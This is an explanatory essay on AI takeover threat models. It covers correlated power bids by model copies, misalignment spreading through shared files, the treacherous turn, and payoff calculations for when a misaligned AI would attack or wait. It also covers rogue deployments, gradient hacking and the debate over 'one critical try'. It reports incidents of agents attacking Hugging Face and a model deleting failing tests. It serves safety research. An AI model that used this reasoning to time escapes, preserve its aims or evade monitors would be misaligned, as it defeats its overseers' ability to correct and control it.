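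This kind is even harder to avoid, because stopping the AIs from communicating does not remove it. How much it adds to the danger depends on how close together in time the AIs would have to act. Carlsmith thought it highly unlikely that they would all choose exactly the same moment without coordinating. A reader of his essay doubted this, because many agents could notice practically any outside event at once and use it as a signal.

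In the long-term correlated case, the AIs' separate bids for power may be spread over a much longer period. Carlsmith imagines one agent escaping from an AI company and copying itself across server farms in one country. Some time later, an unrelated agent does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing about the first. If people fail to contain enough of these escapes, they could eventually lose control, even if the AIs are competing with one another. He thinks this case is easier to avoid than the short-term one because people have more time to deal with each escape. They are much more likely to have regained full control before the second escape if it comes six months after the first than if it comes a few days after.

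The correlated cases are hard to count as chances to take over. Neither escaped agent had such a chance by itself, and each escape would look like a separate rogue deployment, but together they would amount to a catastrophe. A long list of local incidents could therefore also be a single global one that people recognised late. Another reader argued that Carlsmith's scheme leaves out an important case, in which people lose meaningful control before any AI gains a decisive advantage. For example, they might hand more and more research to AIs and then be unable or unwilling to stop when it went badly.

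### Whether copies make one decision or thousands

Whether an advantage is unilateral or coordinated depends on what counts as one AI. In 2024 Carlsmith counted copies of a model as a single agent if they shared a history and were working towards the same outcomes in the world. In his 2025 essay, he suggested it might be simpler to count every running copy as a separate AI. A takeover by 10,000 cooperating copies is unilateral by the first definition and coordinated by the second. The danger is the same under both, and depends on how similar the copies' aims are and whether they would act together.

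Carlsmith notes that alignment is highly correlated across copies with the same weights. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model is misaligned, and a company runs 30,000 copies of it. If each copy had its own independent 1% chance, about 300 would be misaligned and the other 29,700 could help stop them. If the chance applies to the model as a whole, there is a 99% chance that no copy is misaligned and a 1% chance that all of them are. The expected number of misaligned copies is 300 in both cases. But if a takeover needed 10,000 misaligned copies, it would be practically impossible in the first case and have a 1% chance of being possible in the second.

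Copies that share an aim may still act at different times, because they work on different tasks and read different text. If a company again has 30,000 agents, roughly Anthropic's number in August 2026, and each completes 20 tasks a day, together they complete 600,000 tasks a day, or 4.2 million a week. If each task carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of the agent attempting to start a rogue deployment, the company should expect about four attempts a week, or 219 a year. Only about 1.5% of weeks would pass without an attempt.

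Suppose instead that every copy waits for the same signal, perhaps a particular event in the news. The company sees no attempts until the signal comes, and then it may face 30,000 on the same day. If the signal had a 0.73% chance of coming in any given year, the long-run average would again be 219 attempts a year, but more than 99 years in 100 would pass without any. A company that could detect every attempt and saw none for a year could safely conclude that it did not have the first kind of model, but it would have learned almost nothing about whether its model was waiting for a signal.

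Real agents probably fall between these extremes. Nearly all the agents in the July attack ran on the same research model, and most established members of the message board joined in, but some refused. Because the agents could read one another's arguments, the attack does not show how often isolated copies would have made the same choice.

Models from different companies may also be alike. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity* argues that organisations will mostly adapt or imitate the first successful advanced AI, because that costs less than developing something new, so most AIs in use will be aligned or misaligned together. A critic in the discussion replied that systems built with the same algorithms could still differ in alignment, because developers would train them further on different data for different jobs. Even if all the AIs were misaligned, they might not cooperate. Each copy of a model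 might want power for itself, in which case the copies would resemble clones of a ruthlessly selfish person, as Carlsmith points out, and each would have its own reasons to betray the others.

### How misalignment can spread between copies

The calculations so far assume that a model's motives are fixed when the company starts using it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026) argues that they may change later. A model might start with largely benign motives, but a few copies might develop dangerous ones in situations that testers never reproduced, such as an unusually ambitious real-world task. Those copies could then pass their aims to others. Redwood considers this the most plausible way for a near-future model to become consistently hostile to its developers, though it thought this still quite unlikely with the models of the time.

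Copies of a model can influence one another without changing its weights. An agent might, intentionally or not, leave text in a shared codebase that leads later agents to continue its behaviour. Agents can also pick up behaviour from the internet. Redwood gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. A more capable agent could influence other copies deliberately. It might start a rogue internal deployment, move from there into other company systems, and alter the memory files or standing instructions that other copies receive. It might even tamper with the servers that run the model to change how every copy on them behaves.

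How far an aim spreads depends on how many other copies each affected copy influences before the company notices and cleans up. If the average is 0.5, one original case leads to two affected copies, including the original. At 0.9 it leads to ten, and above one the number can keep growing until the company intervenes or the aim has reached every copy it can. These figures are only illustrative, but this kind of spread could turn rare, independent failures into a correlated one. At an average of 0.9, four isolated cases a week would become about 40 affected copies, which would share an aim that the model's other copies did not have.

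Redwood doubts that attempts to spread an aim would begin at random, because a misaligned agent might not try without a good opportunity. Serious attempts could then be concentrated where they were most likely to work, whereas few random attempts might coincide with a good opportunity. An agent that cared only about its current task might be less selective, since it could not wait for a better moment.

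Redwood examined company reports on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, and only Anthropic's explicitly discussed the danger of misalignment spreading between copies of a model. Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview was not careful or strategic enough to spread misalignment without people noticing fairly quickly. Redwood largely agreed but expected this limitation to disappear soon. It also objected that Anthropic still assumed in its overall assessment that the model's motives at the start of its use were representative of its motives later. Redwood wanted Anthropic to assess the spread of misalignment separately, because one copy can influence another through a shared file even when the company's safety measures apply to both.

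## Whether a misaligned AI would act early or wait

A misaligned AI may get many chances to take over, yet people may see few failed attempts, because it can pass up every chance that looks poor. Two older ideas lead to opposite forecasts. In a treacherous turn, the AI behaves well until it can win, then tries to take over. In a sordid stumble, it reveals that it is misaligned before it has learned to deceive people well.

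### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a treacherous turn in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI cooperates while it is weak, increasingly so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it takes over the world without warning and pursues the aims it had all along. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, divide the process into three stages. At first the AI can do only simple tasks, so the difference between its aims and people's has no effect. Later it recognises the difference, realises that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on its own aims, and finds that it can pretend to share theirs. In the last stage people can no longer stop it.

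An aligned AI and a patient misaligned one would both behave well while a developer watched them to decide how far to trust them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, compares this to King Lear, who divided his kingdom after asking each daughter to declare how much she loved him. Two of them flattered him, and they had reason to do so until they held the land.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls it "strategic betrayal" when an AI deliberately poses as aligned until it no longer needs to. LessWrong's short reference entry *Treacherous Turn* also describes a case without pretence, in which an AI cooperates because trading with others gets it more than force would, and stops when that is no longer true. Such an AI might tell no lies while it was weak, and might not even have considered a takeover, so people could not catch it by looking for deception.

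### The sordid stumble

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review that shares its title with Bostrom's book, accepted that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to expect one to be especially likely. He thinks an AI will very probably come to hold human values if people teach them consistently while its intelligence grows to human level, and if it has little computing power to spare. His reason is that holding those values is a much simpler problem than faking them, since "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". He compares the AI to people who live in a foreign culture and very often end up adopting it sincerely. He made this argument in an essay published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, and then in a journal article, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*.

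This is mainly an argument that the AI will turn out aligned. Baum and colleagues use the name "sordid stumble" for the further claim that people will catch a misaligned AI, since Goertzel had not named his view. They read him as saying that an AI is likely to do things people object to before it learns that they object and before it learns to fake better behaviour. On this view, people are still smarter than the AI at this stage, so they see through its first lies and reprogram it or shut it down. Baum and colleagues add that the outcome also depends on how hard people look, because even clumsy lies can fool people who aren't paying attention.

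Today's models learn things in an order that fits Goertzel's argument poorly. A language model reads a vast amount about lying, and about what people disapprove of, before training on practice tasks gives it anything like aims of its own. His condition about spare computing power is also doubtful for models that can write out thousands of words of reasoning before they act.

Stuart Armstrong and a co-author objected that there may be no clumsy first lie to catch. They imagine a company that trains an AI to choose news stories that readers will label "unbiased". Because the AI is trained on the label rather than on actual lack of bias, it learns from the start to make stories *seem* unbiased. It might discover that including one blatantly slanted story among twenty others leads some readers to label the twenty unbiased, and then adapt the trick to readers with different politics. It would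 become steadily more manipulative without ever deciding to lie. A reader replied that developers could put such an AI in a world of simulated people, where they could easily see any manipulation. That would expose the news-picking AI, but not an AI that recognised the test and held back.

Goertzel had suggested looking for treacherous turns in weaker AIs, and researchers on TrojAI, a US government programme on hidden behaviours in AI systems, tried it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how they trained agents by trial and error in simple environments where a signal or another agent stood in for a human observer and the rewards favoured a turn. The agents did not learn a turn this way, although the team could easily instil one by tampering with the training data or giving the agents examples to imitate. This result is weak evidence about language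 models, because a simple agent has to stumble on the whole sequence of cooperating and then defecting before being rewarded for it, while a model that can reason about its situation could work out the advantage beforehand.

The conspicuous misbehaviour of agents in 2026 looks more like Goertzel's stumble. But an agent that only wants to finish its task has no reason to wait, so its carelessness is weak evidence of how an AI with long-term aims would behave.

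### What the AI would weigh

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith says that an AI could rationally attempt a takeover only if it can make plans and stick to them, and its search for plans includes takeovers. It must also care about some outcome far enough ahead for a takeover to help. An AI that only wants to fetch someone a coffee in the next five minutes would gain nothing from taking over the world.

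An AI that meets these conditions compares its favourite takeover plan with what Carlsmith calls its "best benign alternative", the best plan that involves no takeover. Five things affect the comparison:

- how much it values the benign alternative;
- how much it values the world it would have after a successful takeover;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing;
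- how likely it thinks it is to succeed;
- how bad a failed attempt would be for it.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for takeover risk depends heavily on the AI being able to win easily and in many different ways. Such an AI can ignore the possibility of failure and find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing, so even a tiny gain is enough reason to take over. In Bostrom's example, an AI tasked with making at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. Carlsmith points out that this plan loses much of its appeal if there is even a 1% chance that people will respond by shutting the AI down and destroying the paperclip. If an AI has middling odds of success, its choice depends on how much it would gain by succeeding and lose by failing, so knowing that it is misaligned is not enough to predict what it will do.

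### The risk of waiting

The online essay *Can the AI afford to wait?* adds time to this comparison, because an AI that waits may never get its chance. Training might change its aims as a side effect, its developers might correct it, or they might drop it because a better model has arrived or the board has fired the chief executive. People may not care if training replaces one aim that means nothing to them with another, but the change would be a disaster for the AI. It might therefore try to take over while its odds are still poor. The essay concludes that the first attempt may come from a weaker AI than people expect, perhaps one still below human level at many tasks, and that this AI may be easier to defeat.

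Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over if it tries now, and a 60% chance if it tries later and its aims survive until then. If its aims have a 5% chance of surviving, waiting gives it a 3% chance of success (5% of 60%), so it acts now. If they have a 50% chance of surviving, waiting gives it a 30% chance of success, so it waits. It would be indifferent if its aims had a one in twelve chance of surviving.

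The AI that acts now fails 19 times in 20, and when it does, everyone learns that it was misaligned. The AI that waits will more likely than not succeed on its first attempt if its aims survive. If they don't, people may never find out that it had been waiting.

With more than two dates to choose from, the essay expects an AI to weigh the rate of "goal decay" against the rate at which its odds improve. Suppose its odds start at 5% and rise by five percentage points a month. The best time to act then depends on how likely its aims are to survive each month:

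| Chance that its aims survive each month | Best time to act | Odds of success at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Now or in one month | 5% or 10% |
| 80% | In three or four months | 20% or 25% |
| 95% | In 18 or 19 months | 95% or 100% |

(Each row has two answers because the two dates are equally good.) On these numbers, a company that often changes its models' aims will face early attempts that mostly fail, while one that rarely does may see no attempt until the AI is almost sure to win. Frequent retraining also removes many misaligned AIs before they act, but it gives the remaining ones a reason to hurry, and each early attempt still has some chance of succeeding.

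The AI might protect its aims, for example by gradient hacking, which means manipulating its own training to control how it changes. This may be extremely difficult, and the essay's question is whether an AI could do it before it was strong enough to attempt a takeover.

A rogue deployment would be another way for the AI to preserve its aims, because the company cannot retrain a copy that it does not know about. If a hidden copy raised the chance that the AI's aims survived from 5% to 50%, the value of waiting in the first example would rise from 3% to 30%. An AI with poor odds of taking over could therefore have a strong reason to start a rogue deployment early, so that it could wait with less risk of losing its aims. The first failed attempts that people saw would then be attempts at rogue deployments, and a long run of them would not mean that the AI was too impatient to wait for a good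 chance at a takeover.

All of this assumes that an AI wants to keep its present aims. Bostrom argued that it would, because its future self is more likely to achieve those aims if it still has them. In his review, Goertzel doubted that the most powerful AIs would care, since an AI willing to build successors very different from itself might beat one that insisted on continuity. One reader of the essay thought AIs were extremely unlikely to have fixed aims, and so did not expect them to rebel early to protect those aims.

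Other readers questioned whether an early AI would make the calculation well. One expected some systems to try to break out when it made no sense and others to wait when they should have acted. Another replied that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably be quite rational. The first reader answered that an AI could reason well about the world but badly about its own values and future selves, because developers might never have selected it for the second skill. If so, people could get warnings that a perfectly rational AI would not have given.

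### When it would never act

In the examples so far, a failed attempt is no worse for the AI than losing its aims in training. Making failure slightly worse changes the result. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 100, the loss of its aims at 0, and a failed attempt at −3. Even with only a 5% chance that its aims survive, the AI waits, because waiting is worth about 2.9 and acting now about 2.2. Early attempts are most likely from an AI that thinks failing would leave it no worse off.

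Now suppose that people promise the AI something it values at 70 if it never tries to take over, and that they will keep the promise even if they retrain or replace it. Cooperating is then worth more to the AI than a 5% chance of 100 now or a 60% chance later, so it never acts. But if it gets the 70 only when its aims survive, which has a 5% chance of happening, the promise is worth 3.5 to it and it still acts now.

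A promise worth 40 is more troubling because it leads the AI to wait. Attempting a takeover now would forfeit the promise for a 5% chance of success. But if its aims survive until its chance of success reaches 60%, the AI will act, because it prefers a 60% chance of 100 to a certain 40. If its aims have a 5% chance of surviving, the promise reduces the chance of a takeover from 5% to 3%, but it also reduces the chance of a failed attempt, which would have warned people, from 95% to 2%.

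Some readers of both essays thought cooperation could be worth as much as 70 to a misaligned AI. They argued that an AI could trade, seek legal rights or argue openly for its values, and that these options usually look better than fighting everyone else, including other AIs. One of them added that the benefits of a takeover, relative to compromise, may shrink as the takeover gets easier, so even an easy takeover might not be worth it. Another commenter expected an AI whose values had almost nothing in common with people's to value the benign alternative at very close to zero. He also thought that if people tried to make harmless plans the most attractive ones, the AI would choose plans that looked harmless but improved its position.

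Whether a misaligned AI acts early or waits depends heavily on how quickly additional resources lose value to it. An AI with modest aims might get most of what it wanted from a small share of the world's resources. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would value a 1% share at only about 1% of the whole, so no realistic promise of a share would hold it back for long.

### A formal analysis of confrontation

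Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, treats the decision mathematically (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI with broad abilities like a person's). In the model, published in January, the AI receives a reward *r* at each time step for as long as it runs. At each step there is a probability *p* that people shut it down for good. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the AI values each step compared with the one before, so a patient AI has a γ close to 1. If it never confronts people, its expected total reward is

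V(cooperate) = *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

It can instead confront them at once, at a one-off cost *C*. The model assumes that this always works, and from the next step onwards the AI collects its reward with no risk of shutdown:

V(confront) = −*C* + γ*r* / (1 − γ).

Confrontation is rational for the AI if the second total is larger. With *r* = 1, γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, cooperation is worth about 50.25 and confrontation is worth 99 minus its cost, so the AI confronts people if that cost is below 48.75, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. For a less patient AI, with γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, the limit is only about 3.7. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk, the AI would not confront people even if the cost were zero.

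Saklakov then considers how people would respond, assuming that each side knows the other's incentives. If the AI would lose nothing by confronting people, there is no stable peace, because people who know this will shut it down first. If it would lose by confronting them, both sides can rationally leave each other alone. The AI may have more reason to confront people if it expects them to shut it down. The patient AI in the first example would sacrifice up to about 8 steps' reward to escape a 0.1% risk of shutdown, but about 90 to escape a 10% risk. Saklakov acknowledges this effect, but holds the AI's incentive fixed when analysing the conflict.

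The formulas support a weaker conclusion than Saklakov's claim that a misaligned AI will almost inevitably have an incentive to remove people's control. That claim relies on an earlier theorem that, for most reward functions, the best strategy avoids shutdown. Yet in several of Saklakov's examples, a misaligned AI does better by cooperating, because the penalty for avoiding shutdown is too large. The result that an aligned AI never confronts people follows from the model's definition of an aligned AI as one that incurs an enormous penalty for confrontation.

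The model also cannot show whether an AI would act early or wait, because in it confrontation always succeeds and its cost never changes. The AI therefore gains nothing by delaying, and acts immediately or never. Saklakov notes that an AI whose abilities were growing would complicate this. If confrontation instead succeeds with probability *q* and failure means shutdown, then confrontation in the first example is worth 99*q* minus the cost, and the AI needs a better than 51% chance of success even if the cost is zero. With a 5% chance it would cooperate, and it would have a reason to wait if it expected that chance to improve.

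### Whether a model would wait for its successors

An AI company may replace a model long before that model could take over. The model might still wait if it were content for a successor to take over instead. Suppose the company will certainly retire the model, which has a 5% chance of taking over now, and that its successor will try to take over and have a 60% chance of succeeding. If the old model cares only about its own success, it acts now. If it values the successor's success a tenth as much as its own, waiting is worth as much to it as a 6% chance of succeeding itself, so it waits. Waiting is the better choice whenever it values the successor's success more than one-twelfth as much as its own, or more than one-sixth as much if there is only an even chance that the successor will also be scheming.

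Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, doubts that models would behave like this. In an online debate, he said a model would have to start acting covertly for its own ends, care only about taking over the world, identify with later models, and wait several generations until one of them could act. He expected any tendency to pursue misaligned aims covertly to change gradually from one generation to the next, so people could observe it well before superintelligence.

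One respondent asked Barak to suppose that all scheming AIs were perfect allies, each as happy for another to take over as to do so itself. None of them would then need to hurry. The respondent also described a pessimistic case that he thought was not wholly implausible, in which schemers can hide reliably above a certain level of ability but can take over only at some higher level. Researchers could catch and study only the schemers below the first level, which might differ in important ways from those that can hide. If a new training method seemed to stop a model near that level from scheming, researchers could not be sure that it hadn't just made the model slightly better at hiding. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion were among the harder things to study, but still thought that research on current and upcoming models could produce useful insights, even if researchers learned that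 the problem was getting worse.

That models would be allies is a strong assumption, because it depends on what they want. If two generations want the same outcome in the world, neither has much reason to care which of them brings it about. If each wants power or reward for itself, a successor's takeover gives the older model nothing it wants. And if training gives each generation a different accidental aim, the older model might find a successor's rule no better than people's. *Can the AI afford to wait?* considers whether a model could make a binding deal with its changed future self, so that some of its original aim survived, but doubts that an early and probably chaotic AI could manage it.

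The July attack on Hugging Face offers a little evidence of loyalty between generations of models, since some of the agents risked their own chances of passing the test to help the rest. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, so this is closer to cooperation between copies. A second OpenAI model later used the keys they had left behind, which required no loyalty from either model.

A misaligned model that helps to train its successor may be able to pass on its aims, as in the misalignment cycle, instead of relying on the successor to share them by chance. It would then have much less reason to attempt a takeover before the company retires it. Keeping models away from their successors' training would remove that option, and a misaligned model that expected its successor to have different aims would be more likely to act while its odds were still poor.

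## One critical try or many

A misaligned AI that waits until it is strong enough to win will behave well in every test people give it beforehand. This is one reason Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believe people will get only one real try at aligning a superintelligence. Boaz Barak, Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano expect people to learn much more from weaker AIs, although not all three expect people to use those lessons.

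### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods in *A Closer Look at Before and After* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the first period, "Before", an AI is too weak to kill everyone, so people can test it, watch it fail and try again. In the second, "After", a superintelligence, or a group of them, could kill everyone if it preferred to. They argue that developers have to align the AI in the first period and that the alignment has to hold in the second, where they can't test it because nobody would survive a failed test.

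Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a colleague the dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople would be watching, and could still beat him up and deny him the real job. As the real dictator, he could order the army to intimidate parliament and control the next election. His good conduct in the town is poor evidence of what he would do with the army, because he couldn't have gotten away with abusing his power there.

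The comparison understates the difficulty AI developers face, since Bob's mind stays much the same when he changes jobs. An AI's mind might change a great deal as it became a superintelligence, and if it built smarter successors, they might work differently inside from any AI people had studied.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider several ways around the problem. Developers could trick a weak AI into believing that it had a decisive advantage, then train it not to use one. But an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that could really take over, and being told about a weapon is different from having built one and understanding it in detail. Developers might instead learn to read an AI's mind well enough to predict what it would think if it had a real opportunity. But they would be relying on a theory of how AI minds work and change, and they could not really test that theory until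 the AI was able to win. A scheme in which several superintelligences police one another would also have to work the first time.

None of this depends on how fast AI improves. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which defends the book against a critical review, points out that the book's core argument would hold even if AI progress were relatively slow and there were no sudden explosion of self-improvement.

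Yudkowsky's later essay *Irretrievability* uses the example of space probes, which engineers also cannot test in the conditions that matter. In the early 1990s, NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer 330 days into its flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up for 11 months and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes, but no ground test could have reproduced those 11 months exactly.

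NASA designed an earlier lander, Viking 1, to accept software updates from Earth so that engineers could correct mistakes after launch. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and no further update could reach it. This is the closer parallel to AI because the mistake left engineers unable to correct it. A company that plans to retrain a misaligned AI also relies on still being able to update it, and the AI might have reasons to prevent that.

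Space probes sometimes work the first time, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to strong theories and robust tools that they think AI researchers lack. *Irretrievability* uses France's defense in 1940 as an example of having only one try, but one reader pointed out that Germany also had only one try at invading, and its plan worked. An AI would likewise be attempting a takeover for the first time, in conditions it could not fully rehearse.

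### Barak's case for many warnings

Barak answered the example of Bob in the online debate where he also doubted that models would wait for their successors. He said there would be many Bobs, each more capable than the last and each doing real work. The early ones would write short pieces of code. Later ones would do an intern's job, then a junior employee's, and then manage teams of other Bobs. One might become the actual mayor of a town, another might run a province, and another a country.

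For a takeover to come without warning, all of these Bobs would have to seem perfectly helpful until people made them dictators of the world. They would have to hide their intentions every time, at a stage when they still failed at other tasks. Barak considered this possible but highly unlikely. He expected many visible failures of growing magnitude, but allowed that people might explain them away and still end up in a very bad place. In that case, he said, people would have "had many shots and missed them all", rather than missing the only one they had.

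He also objected to treating a takeover as a single event. It would require several abilities, such as hacking and designing biological weapons, which AIs would probably acquire at different times. In hacking, an AI might first match a top expert of 2025, then a top team, then the best government agencies, with noticeable gaps between these stages. People would be using AI to defend themselves throughout. If researchers saw which alignment methods kept working from one stage to the next, they would have evidence about the following stage.

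Barak was partly responding to a scenario in the book, in which an AI called Sable becomes dangerous after a 16-hour run on 200,000 GPUs. He did not believe that an alignment technique would work one day and fail completely after such a run, which would be small compared with all the training before it. He accepted that he could be wrong if superintelligence required a completely different approach from today's. But he argued that superintelligence would then probably take longer to arrive, and that continuing with today's approach would be less risky.

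One respondent agreed that people could observe failures and fix them, but denied that this would test how an AI would behave when it could take over. Suppose developers catch an AI scheming, retrain it, improve their monitors and see no more scheming. The retraining may have worked, or the monitors may have missed a brief thought in which the AI decided not to consider a takeover because it could not win yet. Only a real opportunity to take over would show which was true, and if the AI took over, nobody could improve the monitors and run the test again.

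Another respondent compared Barak's plan to solving problems A, B and C in the hope of learning how to solve D, a different problem. Barak replied that all four were instalments of the same problem, and that people would repeatedly use what they had learned from the first *n* to handle the next. He saw no single "Game Day", because companies were already using their models in the real world and continually giving them more to do.

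Barak's argument is strong against an AI that often has reason to do things it must hide. Even a very reliable liar would eventually slip, by the same arithmetic that applies to Shlegeris's long plans. The argument is weaker against an AI that hides its aims by doing its job well, because it does nothing forbidden that people could notice. Such an AI might still reveal its aims in its written reasoning, or by misjudging when it could win. How many warnings people get therefore depends on how often a misaligned AI has a reason to misbehave before it can take over.

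Barak asked what evidence from current AIs would change the minds of people who disagreed with him. One of them wanted to see close to zero failures on tasks the models could already do, with models practically never deleting a codebase, lying in their reasoning or refusing improperly. If developers couldn't solve these easier problems, he saw little reason to trust them with the harder ones. Another participant warned that if the target were zero, any drop in the failure rate would look like progress, even if it didn't make the models safer.

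### Shlegeris's reply to the dragons

Shlegeris and Yudkowsky argued about the same point in August 2025, in the comments on MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the danger of extinction from AI, written by Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky, Soares and colleagues. *The Problem* argues that many of the difficulties of aligning a superintelligence do not arise in weaker, safer AIs, so people would have to solve them "on the first critical try", with little time to improve their methods.

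Critics objected that this assumed a sudden jump in ability. If roughly human-level AIs existed for a few years before superintelligence, people could study them and put them to work on safety. One critic thought that three such years would make an AI takeover only a third as likely.

Yudkowsky argued that gradual progress would not remove the problem. He imagined a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. The citizens can learn a lot from the dragon while it is a baby, but they must eventually apply what they learned to an adult that could defeat their army, and they must get it right the first time. He argued that this is true whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, and that a hundred dragons with different owners, growing at slightly different rates, would pose the same problem.

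In his reply, also posted under *The Problem*, Shlegeris agreed that no plan could remove all the risk. But he thought Yudkowsky was making a much stronger claim, that experience with safe AIs would probably not carry over to dangerous ones. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if nobody tested it there. The two places differ in many ways, but few of the differences affect the machine. To show that safety measures would probably fail in new conditions, Yudkowsky would have to identify a particular difference and explain why it would make them fail.

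Shlegeris said that if a company kept giving its AIs more power, it would be foolish to assume they would never use it against people just because they had not acted against people while weak. The AIs might be working against their overseers, in which case whether a problem appeared would depend closely on whether they could win. The faults of an ordinary machine have no such tendency to stay hidden until they can do the most harm. If the AIs were not working against people, Shlegeris saw much less reason to expect things to go wrong at the moment they became able to take over.

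So he wanted developers to be confident, before AIs reached that point, that the AIs were not adversaries. This would make the step much less dangerous, though still untested. He thought weaker AIs could help, because an AI might start working against people long before it was better than them at everything. Researchers could then study its hostility and test ways of removing that hostility, with a good chance of noticing when the AI was trying to harm them.

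Later in the thread he added that scheming might be easier than taking over the world. If so, developers would have had to deal with scheming AIs before any AI was able to take over. He saw no particular reason why methods that had prevented scheming until then should suddenly fail at that level of capability.

Yudkowsky answered that current methods were already failing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was deleting tests that its code could not pass, and nobody had stopped AI development to find out why. Shlegeris replied that he was questioning one step of an argument, not predicting that companies would behave well. He thought developers' methods would probably keep working through another tenfold increase in effective computing power if developers had repeatedly improved them against this kind of cheating, seen them work and kept increasing the models' abilities slowly. Yudkowsky was more interested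 in what developers would actually do.

### Twenty-four changes

Yudkowsky then described how even a careful, gradual approach could fail. In his example, 24 things change between the period when people can observe a failure and the period when a failure kills them. Twelve of the changes have earlier, milder versions that attentive researchers notice. Researchers foresee six more and create them in the laboratory to study them, but they miss the last six. Everyone dies because a third of the solutions they tested stop working under the six missed changes.

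When asked what the changes might be, he gave examples such as AIs becoming smarter than any individual human and then smarter than humanity, earlier models building the latest ones, and AIs gaining options they never had in training. He also accepted some of the questioner's suggestions, including that developers might no longer be able to catch an AI that was only pretending to be aligned, and that an AI overseer might gain a reason to conspire with the AI it was watching.

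Shlegeris did not see why there should be two dozen large, sudden changes, since machine learning does not normally produce so many. He did not expect the transition to be comfortable, though, or only one thing to go wrong at a time. Another participant argued that if progress were gradual, most of these changes would arrive separately. But AIs might still decide at around the same time that joining a coup was worthwhile, because one AI's decision to join could make it worthwhile for the next. Joe Carlsmith's analysis of correlated bids for power describes a similar danger.

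Going from "a third of the solutions fail" to "everyone dies" also assumes that the solutions that work wouldn't prevent the catastrophe. One reader thought this assumption unreasonable, because a well-designed system would have redundant safeguards that fail for different reasons. If several monitors watch an AI for signs of bad intentions and any one of them can prompt people to shut it down, the AI has to fool them all.

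Suppose there are six solutions, each with an independent two-thirds chance of surviving the missed changes. If people need all six to work, they will succeed about 9% of the time. If one is enough, they will fail once in 729 times. Yudkowsky's conclusion fits the first case, and his critic's fits the second. Real safety measures are probably a mixture of the two. Monitors can back one another up, but a company may also need every step of a response to work, with a monitor raising an alarm, a person understanding it, and the shutdown succeeding.

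Redundancy also helps less if the safeguards share a blind spot, and a superintelligence would have reason to look for one. Yudkowsky doubted that even two-thirds of the solutions would survive.

He also thought the story made companies seem far more careful than real ones are, since everyone in it looks hard for problems and waits for reasonable solutions before proceeding. He granted that a different policy might make sense if his critics were right about the technology and wrong only about society. A couple of extra years to test solutions might then be enough, and might be less burdensome than a worldwide halt.

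### Test mode and launch mode

Another participant restated Yudkowsky's argument so that it does not depend on there being many changes. Engineers can test a product before release if the differences between the test and real use are unimportant. A crash test is good evidence about a new car because the cars on the road are nearly identical to the one tested. A satellite is harder to test because no laboratory can reproduce years in orbit. A superintelligence poses a further problem because, unlike a satellite, it would know whether it had a real opportunity to take over.

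The participant imagined a satellite with a "test mode" and a "launch mode" that run substantially different software. By law, engineers may test it only in test mode and launch it only in launch mode. They could fix every fault they found in testing and still not know what the satellite would do in orbit. The comparison supports Shlegeris's view of where the danger lies, because testing becomes unreliable when an AI can recognise a real opportunity and behaves differently when it sees one. An AI that recognised the opportunity but did not want to take it would be like a satellite that runs the same software in both modes.

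One answer is to build a fake opportunity so convincing that the AI can't tell it from a real one. The participant doubted that anyone could fool a superintelligence this way. Shlegeris replied that researchers could fool weaker AIs and use them to improve their alignment methods. The participant thought this would replace one untested step with another, since the researchers would then have to apply what they learned from weak AIs to much stronger ones.

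Another answer is that an AI might attempt a takeover before any AI is likely to succeed, because it is reckless enough to act on a 1% chance. People would probably defeat it and could then change how they train AIs, repeating this until they had one that didn't act on such small chances. The participant who raised this idea suspected right away that it was the worse of the two answers.

A rough calculation supports that suspicion. Suppose that half of all possible AIs are aligned, a quarter are misaligned and would gamble on a 1% chance of taking over, and a quarter are misaligned and would wait for a better chance. If people discard every AI that gambles, the share of aligned AIs among the rest rises from 50% to 67%. People learn nothing more by offering the same 1% chance again, because the gamblers are gone and the patient AIs still won't act. The gambles are also dangerous, since twenty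 of them at 1% each carry an 18% risk that at least one succeeds.

Early takeover attempts with poor odds would still give people valuable warnings, and a failed attempt might persuade a company or government that had dismissed the danger. But another participant in these debates observed that even if an AI with a 10% chance of success had tried and failed, an AI that could be confident of winning would still be in a new situation.

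### What people can learn first

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), published three years earlier, Christiano accused Yudkowsky of often conflating two claims. One is that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. The other is that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second.

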